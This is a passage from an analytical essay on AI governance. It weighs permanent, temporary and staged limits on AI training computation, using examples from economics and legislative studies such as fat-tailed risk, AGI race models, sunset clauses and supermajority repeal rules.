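The thresholds above are very sensitive to L, and nobody knows how large L is. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that this kind of ignorance can dominate a cost-benefit analysis. His argument concerns probability distributions with "fat tails", in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially as they get worse.

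Ignorance alone can produce a fat tail. Suppose consumption growth follows a bell curve whose width economists must estimate from limited data. They should average over all the widths that are still possible. The resulting curve looks almost the same as a bell curve in the middle, but extreme outcomes are much more likely. More data greatly improve estimates of the middle but help much less with the extremes, because disasters of that size rarely or never appear in the data.

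Weitzman then considers how much people should sacrifice today to have a little more in the future. The poorer people are, the more they value an extra unit of consumption. As the size of a possible disaster increases, its probability falls as a power of its size, while the value of an extra unit rises exponentially. The value eventually rises faster than the probability falls, so the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is infinite. Weitzman calls this the "dismal theorem".

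He removes the infinity by assuming a lowest possible level of consumption, which he links to how much people would pay to reduce the risk of losing civilization. Suppose they would require 0.1 percent more consumption to accept a one-in-a-million chance of that loss. With a typical aversion to risk, they should then be willing to give up 83 percent of their consumption to avoid a 0.5 percent chance of it. If they would require only 0.01 percent more, the same formula gives 33 percent. Both sacrifices are enormous, but the difference between them comes from a quantity that nobody knows how to measure.

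Pindyck (2011), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, objected that it makes little sense to let the value of an extra unit of consumption rise without limit. If that value is limited, the expected value is finite even with a fat tail, and a thin-tailed distribution can justify a larger sacrifice than a fat-tailed one. The climate economist Nordhaus notes that concluding society should give up nearly everything requires unlimited exposure to losses as well as fat tails. These objections defeat that conclusion, but they are weaker against Weitzman's more modest claim that the answer still depends heavily on whatever limit the analyst chooses.

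Weitzman mentions "runaway computer systems" in a short list of possible catastrophes, but he considered climate change much more worrying than the others. Asteroids worried him less because astronomers know a lot about their orbits and how often they have hit the Earth. Genetically modified crops worried him less because evolution has already tried countless combinations of genes, which makes it unlikely that an artificial one would overrun the wild. By these standards, advanced AI now belongs with climate change, because nobody has a comparable record of AI systems more capable than people, or a comparable reason to think that the damage they could do is limited.

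This does not settle whether to bind. If only L were infinite, any hazard would justify a permanent rule, and if only F were infinite, no hazard would. If both were infinite, they could not be compared. Weitzman himself asks how to weigh the fat tail of climate change against the fat tails of proposed remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering. A permanent rule for AI is a remedy with an especially uncertain tail, because nobody has observed the effects of a rule that cannot end. Waiting may not reduce this uncertainty much. A review can find ordinary flaws in a limit, but it is least reliable at finding rare and disastrous ones, because extreme events seldom appear in the data.

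### Precaution in both directions

Lawyers have tried to write rules that regulators can apply to such cases without good estimates. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposed two. When a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. When a catastrophe is possible, they should take special precautions against the worst case.

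For the computation limit, the option principle favors preparing to bind over binding permanently. But an option protects only against harms that come after people can use it. If the hazard during the delay is 5 percent and L is 1,000, waiting is worth only 16.5 even with a perfect option, compared with 50 for binding now. Governments in that position would also need immediate protection.

The worst-case principle provides this protection, but it is harder to apply. A permanent rule has its own worst case, and people cannot use the principle to choose between two disasters without some idea of how likely each one is. Even where only one side looks disastrous, the principle sets no limit on precaution. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, agrees that an unknown tipping point is a reason for earlier and stronger action on climate change, but seriously asks whether countries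 should return their emissions to 1930 levels. Weitzman raises the worry that precaution, taken too literally, would freeze all progress. With AI, the lost progress might include treatments for fatal diseases and better defenses against pandemics.

Supporters of precaution can answer that delaying progress rarely means losing it permanently. If researchers develop a treatment ten years late, many people will have died who could have lived, but everyone born afterwards can still benefit, whereas extinction is irreversible. This is a good argument for a temporary limit, but a much weaker one for a permanent limit, which could prevent the treatment forever.

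They can also argue that extinction is worse than a terrible rule because people still alive might find a way to improve their situation, which would make F smaller than L. If a ruinous rule is a tenth as bad as extinction, and both losses are very large, the 30 percent threshold falls to about 3 percent. Opponents can reply that people cannot find a way around a constraint if it is permanent, and that a flawed one might itself lead to extinction by blocking a defense against some other threat. The strength of this reply depends on the rule. A ban on training one dangerous kind of model is unlikely to be as bad as extinction, but a rule that put all AI permanently under one government's control might come close.

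Other threats complicate precaution more generally. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not necessarily prevent all of them, even if preventing each would be worth its cost on its own. A rule for AI could also make another catastrophe more likely. Suppose a computation limit lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe during the delay by 2 percentage points, but raised the chance of an equally destructive pandemic by 1 point because it slowed vaccine research. With L at 1,000 and an ordinary flawed limit, a reduction of 2 points would be just enough to justify binding now, but the net reduction of 1 point would not.

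## Checking that the option will still exist and be used

Governments that put off the computation limit leave the decision to whoever holds office later. The 70 units from waiting depend on those officials still being able to impose the limit, knowing what the review found, and acting on it sensibly. Any of these conditions can fail even if no catastrophe happens during the delay.

### How the failures combine

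Let a be the chance that governments can still impose the limit after the delay. Let k be the chance that the evidence reaches the people who decide, and m the chance that they act on what they believe instead of doing nothing. Governments without the evidence would still impose the limit and get 40, as before. Leaving the hazard aside, waiting is worth

a × m × (40 + 30k).

If only k is in doubt, waiting is better than binding now as long as k is above one-third. If only a or only m is in doubt, that value must be above 71 percent for waiting to be better.

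Moderate doubts about all three soon add up.

| Chance that each assumption holds | Value of waiting | Compared with binding now (50) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 20 better |
| 90% | 54.3 | 4.3 better |
| 85% | 47.3 | 2.7 worse |
| 80% | 41.0 | 9.0 worse |

A small hazard can then change which choice is better. In the 90 percent row, a hazard of 1 percent with L at 1,000 lowers the value of waiting to 43.7. However, the table treats the three failures as independent, and a single political crisis might cause them all. If they always happened together, an 80 percent chance of avoiding them would leave waiting worth 56.

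### Building the capacity to act

Governments can improve these odds by preparing. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI propose that governments avoid strict AI regulation for now but spend heavily on being able to regulate well later. They make four assumptions.

- "Transformative" AI, which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, could arrive within ten years.
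- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to manage them.
- Because it will have military as well as civilian uses, governments will inevitably have to oversee it to some degree.
- The capacity to do this takes years to build, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

A government that waits keeps the option to act later only if it builds the capacity to act in the meantime, and Winter and Bullock claim that this takes years. Governments have to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to test models and share information, and write powers that are both flexible and lawful. Winter and Bullock think a government that starts only when the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately. They don't estimate how many years the work takes, but they note that the United States and the European Union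 are already struggling to fill important AI jobs.

Many of the measures Winter and Bullock propose would give governments better information. Developers would report sensitive information, such as the results of safety tests, to a government office and publish the rest. Auditors would check whether companies followed their own safety plans. Employees could warn officials about a serious danger without losing their jobs, even if their employer had broken no law. Governments would also test models themselves and share findings with allies. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months.

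Other measures would preserve the power to act. Better security at AI companies would make it harder for foreign spies to steal model weights, which no government could get back. Legislatures would leave technical definitions to agencies, which can update them faster. For example, SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying its best system. Winter and Bullock also oppose a broad federal ban on state AI laws because Congress, which passed only 27 laws in 2023, would be unlikely to reverse it.

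To help officials use these powers well, governments would pay AI experts more, hire them faster and keep a reserve of private-sector specialists for emergencies. Winter and Bullock would spend almost any amount on this, arguing that a measure with only a 5 percent chance of helping would still be worth its cost.

They reject a hands-off policy because they expect transformative AI to have major military uses. Hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons, even though excessive regulation of nuclear power may have caused many deaths by keeping dirtier energy in use. Governments will therefore step in at some point, and those that haven't prepared may do it hastily and badly.

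They also reject strict early rules, such as a ban on AI research or a license available only to developers who can prove their systems safe. They argue that governments are bad at predicting technology. In 1992 the United States passed a law on home audio recording, and the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete. Rules are also hard to change, and research would continue in authoritarian countries. In the podcast discussion *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) add that regulators who take a precautionary approach may lack the expertise to enforce it. Like Rinehart's case against early laws, these objections are strongest against a permanent constraint.

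However, reports and tests may show that a model is dangerous without stopping anyone from training it, so a high hazard would still call for an interim limit.

### Objections to preparing and waiting

In the Future of Life Institute's *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future* (2026), Bullock discussed the worry that this plan is convenient for the AI industry. Companies would have few new duties, and some of the largest have already asked for audits. But in their essay, Winter and Bullock do not treat companies as trustworthy regulators, because companies have to put their shareholders first and voluntary standards can't bind a company that decides to ignore them. In a shorter article, Bullock (2026) adds that people who want stricter rules should still prefer this plan to the status quo. That is a good defense of the measures, but not of postponing all other rules, which is probably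 what companies would like most.

It is also unclear when governments should stop preparing and act. A reader of AI Frontiers, which published Bullock's article, called this the harder problem. Another pointed out that AI may do harm through a million small decisions, none of which would alarm anyone. Winter and Bullock want governments to be ready to act if it becomes clear that a risk is intolerable, but some catastrophes may give no such warning. They suggest "if-then commitments", rules that legislators pass in advance and that take effect only if a stated event occurs. Action would then depend less on the courage of later politicians, but someone still has to choose the event, and Winter and Bullock do not propose one.

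Politics might block even the preparation. The Biden administration's reporting rule lapsed after President Trump revoked the order behind it, and Winter and Bullock concede that nobody gave a Senate bill on federal AI testing a serious chance of passing. Another AI Frontiers reader doubted that American agencies could build expert staffs after a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 let the president fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Winter and Bullock argue that their measures are still more realistic than the alternatives. California and New York have passed transparency laws, whereas in April 2026 Winter and Bullock saw no realistic chance of an early treaty banning the development of the most advanced AI.

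This makes the preparation look feasible, but the 70 units depend on governments adopting the limit later, which may be no easier than adopting it now. If they can't adopt it now, though, their choice is between preparing and doing nothing, and preparing is clearly better as long as nobody misuses the new powers.

Measures that make governments more able to act may also make them less likely to act well, because a bad government can use the same powers to do harm. For this reason Winter and Bullock left broader emergency powers off their list. They cite the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, in which they think the government abused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation.

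### When a rival will not wait

A government that keeps all its powers can still lose the option if a rival acts first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two competitors developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any cognitive task a person can. It is a revision of the 2025 paper on the race between the United States and China. In the model, the competitor that deploys AGI first is the leader, and the other is the follower.

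Let V be the value of AGI if it is safe, I the cost of deploying it, and π the chance that it is safe, which rises with the time spent on safety research. S is the follower's share of the value. If the AGI is unsafe, each competitor suffers a loss of D, whoever deployed it. The expected payoffs are

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

A competitor deciding whether to go first compares the two. The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The advantage of leading is

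(1 − 2S)πV − I,

which does not depend on D. As long as the follower's share is less than half, each competitor will want to deploy first once V exceeds I / [(1 − 2S)π], however terrible the catastrophe would be.

For example, suppose AGI is worth 100, costs 10, has an 80 percent chance of being safe and gives the follower nothing. If D is 1,000, the leader can expect 80 − 200 − 10 = −130 and the follower −200. Deploying has a large expected loss, but following is worse by 70. If D is 10,000, the figures are −1,930 and −2,000, and the difference is still 70.

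Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of values where competitors deploy AGI despite expecting a loss. In this example, with D at 1,000, the region runs from 12.5 to 262.5. A larger D widens it by raising the value AGI must have to justify the risk, without changing the value at which competitors rush to deploy.

The problem is even worse if each competitor thinks its own system is safer. Suppose D, the loss from a catastrophe, is 1,000, and a competitor gives itself an 80 percent chance of success and its rival 75 percent. It would deploy even a system worth nothing, because it would lose 10 by going first but reduce its expected loss from a catastrophe by 50. In this case, a larger D makes it deploy sooner. Tan therefore doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

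Both competitors would gain a lot by waiting, but only if both wait. If they held off until AGI had a 99 percent chance of being safe, and each then had an even chance of leading, each could expect to gain 34.5, ignoring discounting. If they raced now with the same even chance, each could expect to lose 165.

Tan proposes two remedies. One is a liability that only the leader pays, so that it doesn't cancel. If the leader had to pay P whenever its AGI was unsafe, and the follower's share was zero, it would want to go first only when

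V > [I + (1 − π)P] / π.

Setting P at 2D raises this threshold to the level that is best for the two competitors together, because each of them loses D in a catastrophe. In the example, the threshold rises from 12.5 to 512.5. Nobody could collect the money after an extinction, so Tan would have developers deposit it beforehand and forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. (If deploying without a certificate always led to forfeiture, a deposit of 2(1 − π)D would have the same effect. In the example, that is 400 instead of 2,000.) Tan admits that nobody could deposit twice the loss from a global catastrophe. A smaller deposit would still discourage deployment somewhat, though a developer might be willing to forfeit it in return for world dominance.

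The other remedy is to share the prize, which makes coming second less costly. The share that raises the threshold to the best level for both is

S = (1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D].

In the example this is 48.8 percent. If the competitors split the prize equally, neither would gain by going first. Tan suggests a treaty with a "windfall clause" that would redistribute the profits from AGI. But profits are easier to share than military dominance, and a leader with enough military dominance could refuse to pay.

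Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a more hopeful result in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries choose at the same time between a normal and an accelerated pace of development. The first to build AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates finishes first with probability x, which is below one-half.

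Suppose A is 100, B is 20, c is 50 and x is 25 percent. The table gives one country's expected payoff.

| | Rival keeps to the normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the normal pace | 60 | −10 |
| Accelerate | 30 | 10 |

If the rival accelerates, the country pays the shared cost whatever it does. The cost cancels, as in Tan's model, and accelerating is better by 20. But if the rival holds back, the country can avoid the cost by holding back too, and restraint is better by 30. Mutual restraint is therefore stable whenever

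c > (0.5 − x)(A − B),

which here means whenever c is above 20. Below that level the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did.

Tan attributes the difference to timing. Abraham and colleagues describe countries deciding whether to start a race, while Tan's competitors are already in one and each assume the other will go ahead. If a competitor in Tan's example could rely on its rival to hold back, waiting would be worth at least 0 and deploying would be worth −130, so the size of the catastrophe would matter again. The two models therefore differ mainly in what each side can expect of the other. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, likewise call the race a "trust dilemma" and conclude that cooperation is in both countries' interests.

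Inspections could create some of that trust. In Tan's view, a developer that knew its rival was far behind would have room to slow down, but one that saw its rival about to succeed might rush out an unsafe system. Similarly, in a version of Abraham and colleagues' model with repeated rounds, cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and steady progress brings large benefits in the meantime. Agreements to wait may therefore be weakest just before AGI arrives, when they matter most.

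A race lowers the value of waiting because it raises the hazard and gives governments less time to act. It is a better argument for a joint limit, or for an agreement under which both sides wait and inspect each other, than for one country binding itself alone, since its rival could go on building dangerous systems. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to prepare for the absence of such an agreement by making its AI industry more resilient and developing defenses against rivals' military AI.

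### Whether later decision-makers will be better

Writers on longtermism, the view that influencing the distant future is a key moral priority, have debated a similar question about human extinction. Some are unsure whether humanity's future will contain more good than bad. One argument is that humanity should survive anyway, because later generations can study the question and even choose to end civilization, but nobody can reverse extinction.

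*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people in a terrible future would probably lack the power or the will to end it, since a world whose people had both would be unlikely to become so terrible. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, apply this to the decision whether to colonize space. They think most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, such as misaligned AI, who would make worse decisions than people would today. Lukas Gloor, whom the Forum post quotes, worries more about accidents that become irreversible before compassionate people can take control.

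The objection matters for the computation limit because governments may be least able to impose the limit when they most need it. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI companies or AI systems become too powerful for governments to restrain. If this is equally likely whether the limit is sound or flawed, waiting is worth 56. But if it happens only when AI is dangerous and the limit is sound, waiting is worth 50, no better than binding now.

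A badly motivated government would be worse than a powerless one. It might impose a permanent limit that exempted its own projects and kept it in office, which would do 100 units of harm. If b is the chance of such a government, waiting is worth

70(1 − b) − 100b.

Binding now is then better if b is above 11.8 percent, the same threshold as for a catastrophe with L at 100.

This calculation assumes that today's governments have good motives. Defenders of option value reply that anyone who refuses to leave a decision to later generations must believe that people today are better placed to make it, though later generations will probably know more. If today's governments are as likely as later ones to write a self-serving limit, binding now becomes less attractive too. With b at 20 percent in both periods, waiting is worth 36 and binding now only 22, even if a self-serving limit still brings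 the early benefit of 10.

But more knowledge does not guarantee better values. One reader of the forum post observed that keeping options open works best for people who will make the later choice themselves. Humanity as a whole might reflect carefully and still choose something that a person who kept the options open would find horrifying. Gloor accepts that later generations will know more, and thinks option value makes preventing extinction considerably, but not overwhelmingly, more important.

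Fear of bad successors is also a weaker reason to bind than the 11.8 percent threshold suggests, because that figure assumes binding now would stop them from imposing a harmful rule. A computation limit would stop them from training larger models, but not from permanently enforcing some other rule. If they could do the same harm either way, binding now would be worth 50 − 100b and would be better than waiting only if b were above 28.6 percent.

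## Choosing between permanent, temporary and staged constraints

Governments that distrust their successors can impose the computation limit today as an ordinary law, which a later government can repeal. This gives them an option between a permanent limit and no limit.

### A limit that governments can repeal

Let r be the chance that a flawed limit stays in force anyway, because nobody discovers the flaw or nobody manages to fix it. Let w be the chance of wrongful repeal, in which a later government removes a sound limit. Leaving the hazard aside, a revisable limit is worth

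10 + 70(1 − w) − 30r = 80 − 30r − 70w.

A permanent limit is still worth 50, and waiting for a perfect review is worth 70. If governments repealed every flawed limit and no sound ones, the revisable limit would be worth 80, which is 10 more than waiting because of the early benefit. Its value falls to 70, the same as waiting, if r and w are both 10 percent, and to 50, the same as a permanent limit, if both are 30 percent.

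This comparison favors waiting, which was worth only 54.3 under moderate doubts about whether later governments would follow through. So a revisable limit can be the best choice even if people are fairly often wrong about whether to repeal it. Similarly, early adoption became the better choice in Pindyck's pollution example once society could recover most of the cost.

Permanence is better than revisability when

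70w > 30(1 − r).

If governments always repeal flawed limits (r = 0), a permanent limit is better only if the chance of wrongful repeal, w, is above 43 percent. If they repeal only half of them, w has to be above 21 percent. If they never repeal flawed limits, any risk of wrongful repeal makes a permanent limit better, because the power to repeal can only do harm.

Dividing both sides by 70(1 − r) gives w/(1 − r) > 3/7. The left side is the rate at which governments repeal sound limits divided by the rate at which they repeal flawed ones. Permanence is therefore better only if governments are more than about 43 percent as likely to repeal a sound limit as a flawed one. A procedure that often leads to repeal can still be good if it mostly removes flawed limits.

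### When permanence is worth having

The 43 percent threshold assumes governments are 70 percent confident in the limit. If they were 90 percent confident, permanence would be better once w was above 11 percent, with r still at zero. If they were only 50 percent confident, permanence could never be better. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, reaches a similar conclusion that ordinary laws are better made temporary when legislators' first judgments are likely to be wrong and permanent when they are likely to be right.

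The threshold also depends on how much harm wrongful repeal would do. So far, the only loss has been the 100 units of good that a sound limit would have done. Suppose repeal would also cause 1,000 units of harm, perhaps because developers who had been stockpiling chips all started training at once. Permanence is then better if w is above about 4 percent. But a flawed limit might also do 1,100 units of harm, which would raise the threshold back to 43 percent. A large loss from wrongful repeal favors permanence only if it is large compared with the loss from a flaw that nobody can fix.

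Wrongful repeal becomes more likely over time, because each new government gets another chance at it. Suppose that a limit's effects arrive evenly forever and that nobody restores a limit after repeal. Let d be the discount rate, q the yearly chance that governments repeal a sound limit, and x the yearly chance that they repeal a flawed one. A sound limit then loses a share q/(q + d) of its value, and a flawed limit does a share d/(d + x) of its potential harm. If q is 1 percent, x is 10 percent and the discount rate is 4 percent, the share of value lost, w, is in effect 20 percent, and the share of harm done, r, is 29 percent. The revisable limit is then worth about 57, which is better than permanence. At a discount rate of 1 percent, it is worth only 42.

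People who give the distant future nearly full weight therefore have a stronger reason to want permanence, because over a long enough period governments will repeal almost every revisable limit, good or bad. This reasoning depends heavily on the assumption that nobody restores a sound limit after its repeal. If a later government could bring it back after ten or twenty years, the loss would be much smaller.

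A rule is most likely to be wrongly repealed when it restrains the people who can repeal it. A rule that stops a government from using AI to entrench itself in power is of little use if that government can remove it. Permanence can also be valuable when other people have to rely on a promise, as with Patell and Guest's foreclosure guarantees. A computation limit that mainly prevents accidents has a weaker case for permanence, since governments already want to avoid accidents. Even so, the companies it restricts will lobby against it, and voters will notice missing products more easily than prevented disasters.

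### When lawmakers should act

Economists have applied the theory of waiting to ordinary legislation too. Parisi, Fon and Ghei (2004) treated passing a law as an investment whose cost lawmakers cannot recover if the law turns out badly. According to Fagan and Khan, in *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, they found that lawmakers should delay to the extent that

- the cost of making the law is sunk,
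- the legal environment is becoming more certain,
- the value of having the law is rising over time, and
- its immediate benefits are small.

A permanent computation limit has the first feature in an extreme form. It may also have the third, because AI is becoming more capable, but that favors delay only if a late limit would still work. The last feature corresponds to the early benefit of 10 in the running example. Parisi and colleagues also considered lawmakers who learn from putting the law into force at once, which makes delay less attractive.

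Lawmakers can also vary how precise a law is. Deffains and Obidzinski (2009), in *Real Options Theory for Law Makers*, treated vagueness as a form of flexibility. A precise rule soon goes out of date in a field that changes quickly, so lawmakers gain by waiting until they know more. A general standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care, lets judges adapt it to new circumstances. Deffains and Obidzinski conclude that the less precise a law is, the sooner lawmakers should pass it. This gives regulators an alternative to the waiting that Rinehart recommends.

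However, a law that leaves more to the judge tells people less about what they have to do, as *Economics of a flexible law* (2006) points out. Vagueness also gives officials room to weaken the law by interpretation, as the US government did when it argued that air strikes were not "hostilities", so it may raise w. And a permanent constraint can hardly be vague, because a chip cannot test whether a developer took reasonable care, and a verifier needs a formal specification. Deffains and Obidzinski's reasoning therefore implies that lawmakers should wait longest to adopt the rules that technology can enforce permanently.

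Fagan and Khan added a reason to bring protective laws into effect soon. In their model, a crisis will arrive at an unknown time and becomes more likely as time passes. Lawmakers announce when a protective law will take effect, and people then decide how much to spend on precautions that make the law work better, such as moving near a planned evacuation route. If the law is due too late, a crisis will probably come first and the precautions will be wasted, so people take fewer of them.

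Let U be society's yearly welfare in normal times, S its lower yearly welfare in a crisis for which the law is ready, and K the cost of the law. (If the law is not ready, welfare falls to zero.) Let θ be the chance that the law and people's precautions together avert the crisis altogether. If people's precautions do not depend on the date, lawmakers should act when the yearly chance of a crisis reaches

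dK / ([θU + (1 − θ)S]/d − K).

If people respond to the date, 2θ replaces θ in this formula. With U at 10, S at 4, K at 40, θ at 25 percent and a discount rate of 5 percent, lawmakers should act when the yearly chance reaches 2.9 percent if people don't respond to the date, or 2 percent if they do. Because the chance is rising, lawmakers should act earlier when people respond.

The result depends on the lawmakers in the model counting the benefits of people's precautions but not what people spend on them. If they counted both, people's response would give them no reason to act sooner, because people would already be spending up to the point where a little more precaution costs as much as it is worth. A better reason to hurry would be that people take too few precautions when others share the benefit, but Fagan and Khan leave this out for simplicity. They also assume that everyone wants to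 avoid the crisis. An early date for the computation limit might lead chipmakers to design the enforcement hardware sooner, but it might also lead developers to rush to train large models before the limit took effect.

### Rules that are costly to adopt and costly to leave

A rule can fall between permanent and repealable at will. Haubrich and Ritter (1995), in *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules*, studied a central bank that can commit to zero inflation or keep its discretion to set policy each year as it sees fit. The commitment keeps average inflation down but prevents the bank from responding to shocks. In their numerical example, a bank that had to choose one policy forever would always prefer the commitment. A bank that could commit later should wait when shocks are large, which is the case in 30.1 percent of the situations it might face. The chance that it would go five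 years without committing is only about 0.25 percent, so waiting delays the commitment but does not prevent it.

Haubrich and Ritter then let the bank abandon its commitment at a cost. The bank should commit only when the advantage justifies the cost of committing, and abandon the commitment only when the disadvantage justifies the cost of leaving. Otherwise, it should keep its current policy. Similarly, governments should sometimes keep a limit on AI that they would not adopt today, so a slow repeal does not always mean that the procedure has failed.

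Making the commitment harder to leave had almost no effect on when the bank should make it, because the bank would seldom want to leave. This probably doesn't hold for a computation limit. Each shock in the example lasts for one year, so a bank that regrets its commitment will soon be glad of it again, but a flaw in a computation limit may last.

### Expiry dates

Governments can make a rule revisable in several ways. The table shows how each one changes r and w compared with an ordinary law that a majority can repeal at any time.

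| Form | Flawed limit stays (r) | Wrongful repeal (w) |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Lower | Higher |
| Scheduled review | Lower | Slightly higher |
| Supermajority needed for repeal | Higher | Lower |
| Trial period, then permanence | Low during the trial, 100% afterwards | Some risk during the trial, none afterwards |
| Permanence in one domain | 100% in that domain | Zero in that domain |

Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that "the earth belongs always to the living generation" and that every law should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that this would cause instability and factional struggles.

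If legislators do nothing, an ordinary law continues, but a law with an expiry date, or sunset clause, ends. Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, argues that this difference matters most for powers that a US president wants to keep. The president can veto a repeal, so ending a permanent power usually takes two-thirds of Congress, whereas a temporary power ends unless a majority votes to renew it.

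If inertia is the main problem, an expiry date can do more harm than good. Suppose governments always learn whether the computation limit is sound, but fail to pass any law about it one time in five. Without an expiry date, a flawed limit has a 20 percent chance of staying in force, and the limit is worth 74 units. Adding an expiry date gives a sound limit a 20 percent chance of lapsing and lowers the value to 66. The expiry date is better only if a flawed limit would do more than about 233 units of harm instead of 100.

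Legislatures might also renew the limit out of habit, in which case the expiry date would change little. The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. In a study of temporary laws in Israel, Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) found that most had expired, contrary to the common assumption. Temporary laws had grown from 3.49 percent of new legislation under the first parliament to 15.41 percent under the nineteenth.

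The US Congress has renewed some temporary laws and let others lapse. In 2006 it renewed most of the temporary parts of the USA PATRIOT Act, an antiterrorism law. It has kept renewing Section 702, a surveillance power, once in the early morning shortly after it had expired. *Lasting Legislation* describes more than a hundred tax provisions with expiry dates, and legislators renewed important ones at the end of 2010. But Congress let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse, despite proposals to make it permanent. It renewed the law on independent counsels, who investigated senior officials, several times before letting that lapse too.

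These records show only how often laws end, so they can't be used to judge how often laws should end. People disagree about whether the assault weapons ban saved lives, so some see its expiry as a wrongful repeal and others as the timely end of a flawed law. The Israeli figure does refute the claim that expiry dates never work.

Renewal may become more likely as people come to depend on a law. *Unintended Legislative Inertia* describes a public subsidy that legislators adopted as a local fix for a temporary problem, but that grew in scope and size until it was extremely difficult to repeal. Companies that make approved chips or profit from the absence of larger competitors could have a similar interest in keeping a computation limit. Summarizing research on US states in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt concludes that expiry dates work best when the threat of expiry is credible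 and renewal is a deliberate choice, and that they otherwise become "symbolic deadlines".

The length of the term also matters. Gersen expects interest groups to treat a law with a distant expiry date much like a permanent one at first, while a very short term makes legislators fight over the law repeatedly. Some German states set terms of five years and Texas sets terms of twelve, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Effectiveness and of sunset legislation and review clauses*. AI has changed so fast that even five years may be too long for a limit on computation.

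An expiry date may also make a limit easier to adopt. *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) cites earlier research suggesting that bills with sunset clauses are more likely to pass. If governments cannot agree on a limit without an expiry date, 66 units from a temporary limit are much better than nothing.

### Scheduled reviews

A review can make legislators re-examine a rule without automatically ending it. It lowers r by helping people find flaws, and it gives opponents only a modest extra chance to attack a sound rule.

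Many US states have combined reviews with expiry dates, mostly for government agencies. Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, explain that reviewers can recommend letting a law or board expire, keeping it with changes, or keeping it as it is. In Texas, the review described in the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) produced 100 recommended changes to statutes and 106 directives to managers, with estimated savings of $135 million over five years. So a review can be useful even if it abolishes little. But savings measure only government spending, so they are a poor guide to whether reviewers would spot a flaw in a safety rule.

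Other states had less success. About half of them adopted some form of sunset review after 1976, but it soon fell out of favor because reviews took a lot of work and seemed to bring few benefits. Gersen quotes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who thought that states had abolished only trivial regulations, which they would probably have repealed anyway. If Calabresi was right, these reviews barely lowered r. Later evidence is more favorable. The Cicero Institute's *New Research* describes a study by Quandt that compared states from 1963 to 2022. According to Quandt's summary, the most consistent gains came from reviews of agencies, though the size of these gains varied a lot between states.

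A review of the computation limit could fail because the reviewers lack good evidence or because nobody acts on what they find. Governments could reduce the second problem by requiring a vote on each recommendation.

### Larger majorities for repeal

Requiring a supermajority, such as two-thirds, for repeal helps protect sound rules but also protects flawed ones. Suppose nine states vote once, independently, on whether to repeal the computation limit. Each has a 70 percent chance of voting for repeal if the limit is flawed and a 40 percent chance if it is sound.

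| Votes needed for repeal | Flawed limit stays (r) | Wrongful repeal (w) | Value of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 10% | 27% | 58.4 |
| 6 of 9 | 27% | 10% | 64.9 |
| 7 of 9 | 54% | 3% | 62.1 |
| 8 of 9 | 80% | 0.4% | 55.6 |
| 9 of 9 | 96% | 0.03% | 51.2 |

A two-thirds threshold for changing the constraint works best here. Requiring unanimity is worth barely more than making the constraint permanent, so a hardware rule that needs every state's signature for an update is close to permanent, regardless of its label in the treaty.

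If the states can vote repeatedly, they need a higher threshold, because opponents of a sound limit have to win only once. With ten independent votes, a two-thirds rule would lead to wrongful repeal 65 percent of the time, and the limit would be worth about 35. Requiring eight of nine would raise its value to 74. Real votes are not independent, since a state that misjudges the limit one year will probably misjudge it the next, so the best threshold is likely in between.

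*Supermajority voting rules* gives a theoretical reason for such requirements. People who know they will be tempted to change a good policy later can require a majority large enough to make changing it difficult but not impossible. The same reasoning could explain why constitutions usually require a supermajority to amend them. *Mechanisms for the Control of Fiscal Deficits* finds that letting a supermajority of parliament approve a deficit can, under certain conditions, be better than both a strict ban and no rule. But when the government's majority is already large, bargaining over the extra votes can distort spending and leave society worse off. Similarly, if other states needed one state's vote to fix the computation limit, that state could demand favors in return.

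### A trial before permanence

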